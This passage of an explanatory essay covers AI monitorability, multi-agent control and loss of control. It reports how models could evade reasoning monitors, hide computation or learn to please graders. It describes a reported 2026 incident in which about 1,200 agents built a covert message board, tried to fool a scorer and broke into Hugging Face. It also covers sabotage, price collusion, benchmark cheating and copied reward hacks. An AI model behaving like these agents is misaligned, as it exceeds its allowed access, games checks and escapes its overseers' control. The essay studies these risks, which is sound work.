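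GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits this trend. According to the trade publication Forkast, it scored 60.9% for controlling its written reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast presented the rise as an improvement, but OpenAI took it more seriously and reported that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so.

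OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This suggests that Astra could evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning, because it would have to write down its reasoning on harder ones. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore be better behaved, but its good behaviour may also be harder to verify.

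### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model could also do more of its reasoning without producing text. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-weight language model that does this through recurrent depth, passing its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. It can use more computation on a hard problem by repeating the block more times, whereas most reasoning models would write more text.

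The 40-layer model in the earlier example took 4,000 layer steps to write 100 tokens. If it ran all its layers three times per token, it could do the same number of steps while writing about 33 tokens. The clerk would have a third as much text to check, and the model would do three times as much computation before writing each token.

In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Other outlets identified the technique as recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that experts feared this was a step towards models with opaque reasoning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few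 red lines.

Pachocki replied that the reporting was confused. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a company's guide to the technique, quotes him as saying that the computational depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much extra hidden computation Astra can do per token, but it doesn't rule out recurrent depth, since a model that ran its layers twice could fit within the limit.

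Reusing layers may matter less than the headlines suggested. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that it adds computation between tokens, as making the model larger would, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. But OpenAI's November study, which Korbak co-authored, found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without text, so architecture can contribute to such a fall even if it wasn't the main cause in Astra.

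If intelligence is the main cause, avoiding recurrent depth would only delay the problem. Korbak also wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI has committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable and says it won't let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define that limit.

The obvious substitute would be to read the activations directly, as researchers did with the Sokoban network. Researchers have also traced some of the computations inside language models, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that even the most extensive of these explanations hold only for the prompts studied, whereas their own account of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input.

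A tool that translated activations into text could show the clerk that an assistant seems to intend to delay a payment, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention a delay. But the translation might also be wrong. Researchers checked their reading of the Sokoban network by editing the plan and seeing whether the boxes moved differently. A translation of a language model's activity needs similar checks before anyone relies on it to approve a payment.

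### Models that learn to please their grader

Training could produce an unwanted goal, such as pleasing the grader. Farquhar and colleagues mention sycophancy, in which a language model trained on human feedback says what users probably want to hear. This goal is hard to detect because the grader, the users and the developers usually want the same thing, much as every door in Hubinger and colleagues' maze was red.

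A useful test has to separate what the grader rewards from what people want. The programming experiment did this, and ordinary training produced a model that earned high rewards with easy tests and bad code. But this result doesn't show whether the model was pursuing reward as a goal or had learned a habit that happened to earn it. The difference would matter in a new setting where the habit no longer worked, because a model pursuing reward would look for another way to score well.

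More varied training might not prevent this. Mazes with doors of many colours would teach the agent that redness doesn't matter, but variety could also favour seeking reward, because that strategy can work in every environment.

Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes. If they use one environment for all of them, a habit that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they divide the episodes equally among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes. Honest, careful work may also succeed everywhere, so varied training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker. But if the grader always rewards both, varying the environments doesn't help training select careful work over pleasing the grader.

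An invoice assistant that cared about accurate payments would report a mistake even if the clerk was unlikely to notice it. One that wanted a good rating might leave the mistake out of its summary, and its written reasoning might not show why. If the clerk approved the payment based on that summary, the payment monitor wouldn't catch the mistake.

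## Does a group of agents stay controllable if each one is?

A company that doesn't trust its invoice assistant's summaries could have a second assistant check them, or split the work between several assistants. It would then have a multi-agent system, and the controls it had tested on one assistant would have to work for the group. Some controls would still work, such as a monitor that blocks unapproved payments, provided the new assistants can't forge approvals or edit the monitor's records. Other controls fail even though every assistant follows its own rules.

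### Two rules kept and a third broken

Suppose a supplier emails invoice 1047 and also uploads it to the company's web portal. One assistant handles the mailbox and another the portal. Each has its own monitor, which has access only to that assistant's payments and stops it from paying any invoice twice. The company also requires that the two assistants together pay each invoice at most once.

| What happens | Mailbox monitor sees | Portal monitor sees | Company's rule |
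|---|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant pays | Nothing | Nothing | Kept |
| The mailbox assistant pays | One payment | Nothing | Kept |
| The portal assistant pays | Nothing | One payment | Kept |
| Both assistants pay | One payment | One payment | Broken |

When both assistants pay the same invoice, each monitor sees exactly what it would see if only its own assistant had paid. So the monitors can prevent the double payment only if one of them never lets its assistant pay such invoices.

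The company could therefore divide the suppliers between the assistants, but then neither could take over the other's work. It could also keep a shared ledger in which an assistant has to claim an invoice before paying it. Checking and claiming would have to be a single step that only one assistant can complete, because otherwise both could check at the same moment, find the invoice unclaimed and pay it.

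An auditor who compares the two payment logs at the end of the day will notice the double payment, but by then the money has gone.

Attackers have exploited the same weakness. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was visible only when the subtasks were viewed together.

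### When pooled logs are not enough

Sometimes even an auditor with every log can't tell whether the group broke a rule. Suppose one log records the clerk's approvals, another records payments, and neither records the time. The rule requires approval before payment, but either order leaves one entry in each log. Stavros Tripakis uses an abstract version of this example in *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005). Synchronised clocks would show which came first, but he points out that they are often impractical.

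A designer would like to know in advance whether the logs will be good enough. Let P₁(ρ) be what the first observer records of a history ρ, and P₂(ρ) what the second records. The pooled logs are enough if, for every permitted history ρ and every forbidden history ρ′,

P₁(ρ) ≠ P₁(ρ′) or P₂(ρ) ≠ P₂(ρ′).

For systems that finite automata describe, an algorithm can always check whether a single observer can tell permitted histories from forbidden ones. It removes the events the observer can't see from both sets of histories, then tests whether the resulting sets overlap. Tripakis (2001) proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* that no algorithm can do this check in general for two or more observers.

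A puzzle called Post's correspondence problem helps explain why. The player has a set of tiles, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom, and may use each tile as often as needed. The aim is to lay a row of tiles that spells the same string along the top and the bottom. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because one string can become longer than the other by any number of letters before they match.

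Suppose one observer sees which tiles a system lays and the other sees the letters it prints. In permitted histories the system prints the top words on the tiles, and in forbidden ones it prints the bottom words. The observers can confuse a permitted history with a forbidden one exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a general method for checking logs would also solve the puzzle.

Finding separate supervisors that can act is no easier. Tripakis showed that a related control problem is also undecidable, and Thistle took up the same difficulty in *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (2005). Komenda and Masopust explain in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that the difficulty arises when the supervisors must also leave the system able to finish its work. Without that requirement, the supervisors could block everything. Some of these problems have no solution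 unless the supervisors communicate.

As with Rice's theorem, the result rules out a general method but not solutions to particular cases. An algorithm can also handle a useful class of rules, those where each violation can be detected by at least one monitor on its own. Each monitor can then give a yes or no, and the company can require a yes from all of them. Tripakis showed that software can check whether a rule has this property and build the monitors. The rule against double payment doesn't have it, as the table shows.

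### Secrets that leak only when systems are joined

Connecting two systems can also break confidentiality. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed this for noninterference, the condition that nothing secret affects what an outsider sees.

Suppose two assistants exchange confidential messages. At the end of the day, each reports on a public page whether it handled an odd or even number of them. A rival supplier wants to know whether a secret quote reached the first assistant that day. To hide this, each assistant tosses a coin and sends one dummy message if the coin lands heads. Each report is then equally likely to be odd or even whether or not the quote arrived, so neither report by itself reveals whether it did.

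But if the assistants send the dummies to each other, both count every dummy. The quote is the only message that just one of them counts, so the rival can tell that it arrived by checking whether the two reports differ. Testing each assistant alone would not have exposed this leak.

This happens only if the connection runs in both directions. If the second assistant sent its dummies to someone else, only the second assistant would count them, and the difference between the reports would be random again. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that joining systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of joining them with feedback that also preserves it. Agents that work together normally have feedback, because they answer one another.

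### Coordinators and peers

A group of 1,200 agents has 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. If one agent coordinates the others and they can communicate only with it, there are only 1,199 links, and a monitor at the coordinator can read every message. People can also send new instructions to a single place. However, a mistake by the coordinator can reach every other agent.

This advantage depends on the agents having no other way to communicate. A single shared folder can connect all 719,400 pairs, although a diagram would show only 1,200 connections to the folder. Tripakis notes that even controllers with no link between them can sometimes communicate through the system they control, because one can change it in ways that another notices.

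Appointing a coordinator in the prompt doesn't force the other agents to work through it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups had no particular structure, some had set roles, and some had a prompt that made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take its assignments. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad. The agents in every version shared a forum and a code repository, so the software didn't make anyone go through the chief executive.

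### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims get in each other's way; conflict, where agents' aims clash; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people need them not to. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.

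Anthropic's experiments produced all three kinds of failure. When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117. The queue became useless because each agent had a reason to resubmit quickly.

To study conflict, the researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or weren't settled. A team of invoice assistants could have the same problem if one had to collect early-payment discounts and another had to keep cash in the bank, since each would keep undoing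 the other's payment schedule.

In an experiment on collusion, three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Hammond and colleagues include a real-world case of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations.

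Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on the fantasy game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. So a second copy of the invoice assistant is a weak check on the first, just as a second run is.

Even giving agents different information doesn't always help. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups built on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

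### Groups less careful than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups built on the same models. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. Each scenario came from a real case in which an American regulator had acted against a company, so the most profitable advice could be harmful. In two more tasks, a team wrote software to recommend news or choose treatments for intensive-care patients.

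The groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. But the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues counted only proposals that did what the client had asked. On a task about growing a social media business, single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and groups averaged 3.41.

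Another language model assigned the scores, so people also rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one. Their ratings showed the same gap but correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.57).

Dividing the work seems to explain much of the result. An agent responsible for costs focuses on costs and overlooks ethical limits on the whole project. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. A single agent's refusal does little to stop a group if the rest can work around it. Adding simple reviews didn't solve the problem.

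Shen and colleagues chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and they don't claim that every model shows the effect. They also measured what the systems proposed, not whether people could stop them. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study mathematically whether people can stop a group of agents. In the original off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off. With several agents, each one's best choice also depends on what the others do. Agrawal and colleagues show that even if each agent would accept intervention on its own, the group may not.

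### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one in its own sandbox. But all of them could use the same package repository, an internal service for installing software, where they could leave entries that other agents could read.

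METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them realised that others were using the repository and left a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

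Most of this activity concerned the program that scored the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Some of the agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to find clues about the scorer, and hundreds of others joined on 11 July. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 already established on the message board. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

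The group did things that its members would have had little reason or ability to do alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Some agents also became coordinators without being appointed. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their shared projects. The group therefore had a hierarchy and a way of stopping work, but humans did not control either.

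OpenAI had designed many separate free-running agents but was running a different type of system, a multi-agent one. The agents had shared state in the repository and a channel that the design didn't include. Testing one agent in an empty sandbox would have tested a different system. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the list of possible events was incomplete, so any guarantee based on it would have failed.

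Erasing the shared state didn't solve the problem. Agents had already used the repository for messages in June, and one had gained administrator access to it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, and on 6 July it moved to a fresh copy of the service, which wiped the old messages. Within about two days, new agents had set up a new board, since they still had the means and the reasons to write messages.

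METR found that agents also shared some files through outside services, though these carried a small minority of the traffic. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case in tests of another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate between runs.

Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations, so the incident doesn't show how well those systems would have worked. OpenAI also believes that training agents to take work from an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to one another. If so, the channel let the agents form a group, but their training affected what they did as a group.

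### What METR could and couldn't establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which covered most of the relevant activity. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to ask OpenAI for any further data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report indicated otherwise.

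METR's agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded similar behaviour in training since May, further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs. METR therefore provides strong evidence of how the group worked, but much less about why OpenAI failed to prevent its behaviour.

The investigators also had trouble working out what the agents had done. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records. To read them all in six days, METR relied on groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading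 about. METR didn't catch them lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

It is also unclear what ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. If the 12 July shutdown was an accident, it is not evidence that anyone could have stopped the group on purpose.

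In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings of one way people could lose control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. The panel emphasises the agents' goals and capability more than the shared service. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but cautions that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. It also notes that such failures cross company and national borders. Hugging Face, for instance, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents. The panel adds that no organisation or country sees enough of these failures to recognise every pattern.

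### A team of 1,000 under supervision

Anthropic has since run a group of nearly the same size on purpose. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. It could reach the model, a code repository and a shared database only through a gateway. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database could process simultaneous claims safely, which the two invoice assistants needed for their ledger. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

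People supervised the team's boundaries and actions more than its mathematics. The team received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 results from an earlier proof. After that, no researcher directed the work, although the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version, described in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), had taken 11 days and 13 million lines of code. Dozens of agents worked on that version under a researcher's direction, using a platform designed for mathematics that Anthropic introduced after the agents kept losing track of the work. The new proof was a seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens. Evidently, a large group of agents can do difficult work even with tight limits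 on where they can send information.

| | Hugging Face incident | Proof team |
|---|---|---|
| Intended design | Isolated agents | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Shared service | A package repository that nobody intended as a channel | A database and code repository behind one gateway |
| Checks on actions | Monitoring disabled | A classifier before each command or edit, and a monitor afterwards |
| Task | Impossible for many agents | Known to be possible |
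| Check on the result | A scorer that agents tried to fool | Software that verifies every step of a proof |

The two groups differed in many ways, including their models and training, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. The proof team had little reason to look for another channel, since it already had one and its task was achievable. By finishing the proof, it showed that a large group can work under these checks, but not how the checks would perform against 1,000 agents trying to get around them.

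The task was also unusually easy to check. The proof software accepts a correct proof and rejects a faulty one no matter how the agents produced it, so two agents that share a mistake can't get it accepted by agreeing with each other. A company with 1,000 invoice assistants could copy the gateway, the shared database and the classifier, and it could check each payment against a purchase order. But it would have no such test for the thousands of emails its assistants had sent to suppliers.

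## How much depends on a system's type, and how much on its capability and training?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were both groups of about a thousand, but only the second group stayed within its limits, so type alone can't explain the difference. Researchers could measure how much type matters by grading many systems and comparing the grades with what happened, or by changing a system's type while keeping the same model, but they have done little of either so far.

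### Schemes for grading systems

In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed profiling AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, instead of giving each agent a single grade. An invoice assistant with access to the bank has more efficacy than one that only drafts emails, even if both use the same model. But generality and goal complexity depend heavily on what the model can do, so a profile reflects both type and capability.

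Kevin Feng and colleagues, also in 2025, graded agents by the user's role. At the lowest of their five levels, the user is an operator who directs the work. At higher levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company could run a very capable model at a low level of autonomy.

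*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) bases its five levels on what a system can change about itself while it runs.

| Level | What the system can change | Example for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Code pays whenever the amount matches the order |
| 2 | Its memory and internal settings | It learns that supplier A sends credit notes separately |
| 3 | Which ready-made tool or strategy it uses | It switches between paying early for discounts and holding on to cash |
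| 4 | How its tools and steps fit together | It adds a contract check before payment |
| 5 | Its goals | It decides that good relations with suppliers matter more than discounts |

Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. Eslami and Yu call this authority "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy, the ability to act without outside intervention. A system that follows one fixed rule for years is fully autonomous but has no agency.

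They adopted the levels from earlier work and matched each one to a kind of system that control theorists already study. At Level 3, for example, frequent switching can make a system unstable even if every strategy is sound. Suppose that under either payment strategy, the gap between the company's cash balance and its target shrinks at a rate λ, but each switch can multiply the gap by up to μ. If the assistant keeps a strategy for a time T, the gap is sure to shrink overall only if μe^(−λT) < 1, or

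T > (ln μ)/λ.

If the gap shrinks at a rate of 10% a day and a switch can double it, the assistant has to keep each strategy for about seven days. This is a simple case of a standard condition in control theory. Eslami and Yu mainly argue that adaptation, switching and delays can destabilise a system together even when each is harmless alone. But an engineer applying such conditions to a real agent would need values for λ (the rate at which the gap shrinks) and μ (the factor by which a switch can multiply it), which are hard to obtain for a language model.

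*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on where a company deploys a system, what resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do with them. It doesn't assign levels to systems. It also sets aside what the model is able and inclined to do, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how this contributes to loss of control.

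That reason is practical and doesn't imply that the model matters less. Stix and colleagues expect growing capability and commercial pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an ordinary malfunction could also trigger a loss of control.

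### Grading two invoice assistants

Suppose one version of the invoice assistant is a fixed workflow that runs overnight. A model matches each invoice to an order, and code pays every match without human approval. The other version is an agent that chooses its own steps and keeps notes on suppliers, but a monitor blocks each payment until the clerk has approved the exact amount and account.

In Eslami and Yu's scheme, the workflow is at Level 2, because they count a model's reasoning as a changing internal state, and the rest of the workflow is fixed in code. The agent is at Level 4, or Level 5 if it can revise its own goals. The agent is harder to predict, but the clerk can stop any of its payments, while the workflow's payments have already gone out by morning.

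Feng and colleagues' scheme ranks the two versions in the opposite order. It places the workflow at the highest level because the clerk only observes it, and the agent one level lower because the clerk approves its payments. Both gradings are reasonable, since Eslami and Yu measure how much the system decides about how it operates, while Feng and colleagues measure how much the person still decides. A company that wanted to know which version it could control would also have to ask what each can do before anyone can react.

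No one seems to have checked any of these schemes against outcomes. Eslami and Yu illustrate theirs with simulations. Stix and colleagues place 12 scenarios from the literature on a scale from easily contained deviations to human extinction, but the scale rates the harm rather than the system. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

A proper check would require grading many systems in advance and then counting failures per thousand tasks at each grade. Existing lists of incidents don't contain enough information for this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, sorted by kind of misbehaviour and severity. About 43% involve overeagerness, and 3.4% count as severe. But the reports aren't sorted by type of system, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers,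 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but all involved agents, so they can't show whether agents are harder to control than simpler systems.

### Different models in the same scenarios

There is better evidence about models. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, in which 20 models face the same 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without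 filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate, 62.8%, is 78 times the lowest, 0.8%. Small differences between models with similar rates could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large for that. A company that replaced the model in its invoice assistant could therefore change the assistant's behaviour a great deal without changing any of its permissions.

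The comparison doesn't separate capability from training. GPT-6.2 Sol is a cheaper model than Astra but cheats about as rarely, which suggests that the developer's training matters more than capability. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5, but as a newer model it may be both more capable and differently trained. These results don't support the idea that more capable models always cheat more.

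Models' ranking also depends on the test. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. A company that chooses a model for its low cheating rate therefore can't assume that it will also resist instructions hidden in invoices. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

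The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found smaller differences in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at rates of 11.4% and 12.6%, so there was no clear trend with capability among OpenAI's models. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on capability.

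These tests measure how often a model breaks the rules when it has the chance, not whether a person could have stopped it. Because the researchers gave every model the same scenarios, the tests also can't show how much a different type of system would have helped.

### The same models in different company

The opposite experiment would run one model as a chatbot, as part of a fixed workflow, as a free-running agent and as a member of a team, then measure how often people could stop it. No published study seems to have done this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six models. Vaid kept the models the same and changed what the agents could see of one another's work.

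When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any shared work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid ran versions of the experiment that differed only in how the cheat was labeled, and most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

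For a team of invoice assistants, marking a bad entry in the shared ledger as an error may therefore not be enough, because the others can still learn from it how to cheat. The company might have to remove the entry from their view. But the experiments only partly test the effect of type. They changed what the agents read, and a single agent might react the same way to an old cheat in its own notes. The cause would then be shared state, whether or not there was a team.

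Changing the agent software in Chen and colleagues' memory tests, or adding Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL, also had large effects while the models stayed the same. For at least some kinds of failure, then, the software around a model can matter as much as the large differences between models in Gray Swan's test. But the studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

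### Attempts and limits

The two explanations are easier to compare if one divides the chance of harm into two factors:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

Training mainly affects the first factor, and the system's permissions mainly affect the second. Suppose two models attempt a forbidden payment as often as Gray Swan's best and worst models cheated, and the company can add a limit that stops 99% of attempts. The 99% is invented for the example. Out of 1,000 runs, the expected numbers of forbidden payments are:

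| Model | No limit | Limit that stops 99% | No route to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 0.8% of runs | 8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Attempts in 62.8% of runs | 628 | 6.28 | 0 |

Choosing the better model reduces the payments 78-fold, and adding the limit reduces them 100-fold. Neither effect is always larger, because their sizes depend on how good the limit is and how different the models are. If the company has removed every route to the bank, the choice of model makes no difference to payments.

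A more capable model can weaken the limit by getting past it more often. If it got past the limit half the time, the version that attempts a forbidden payment in 0.8% of runs would make 4 such payments per 1,000 runs instead of 0.08. That is almost as many as the badly behaved but less capable model makes with the original limit. A developer could therefore make a model both better behaved and more capable and still leave the company with less control.

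### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers all these factors. Anthropic argued separately that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that misalignment could cause. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

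For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment risk in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

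This is the strongest expert support for the view that capability matters most, but it is a judgement based on a fairly light review of Anthropic's internal report, without the broader access METR has had in other work. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. The question was also about catastrophe, and a model too weak to cause one can still be capable of emptying a company's bank account.

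If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, a finding of low risk holds only while those limits remain. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, this time with extensive access to non-public data. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

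The effect of training is harder to measure because developers rarely change training in isolation. METR has asked for investigations in which, after a serious incident, outside researchers would search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Such ablation tests would provide a controlled comparison for the effect of training, similar to the one Gray Swan provides for whole models.

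### A limit that wasn't there

The equation above assumes that the limit exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which it didn't, and Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

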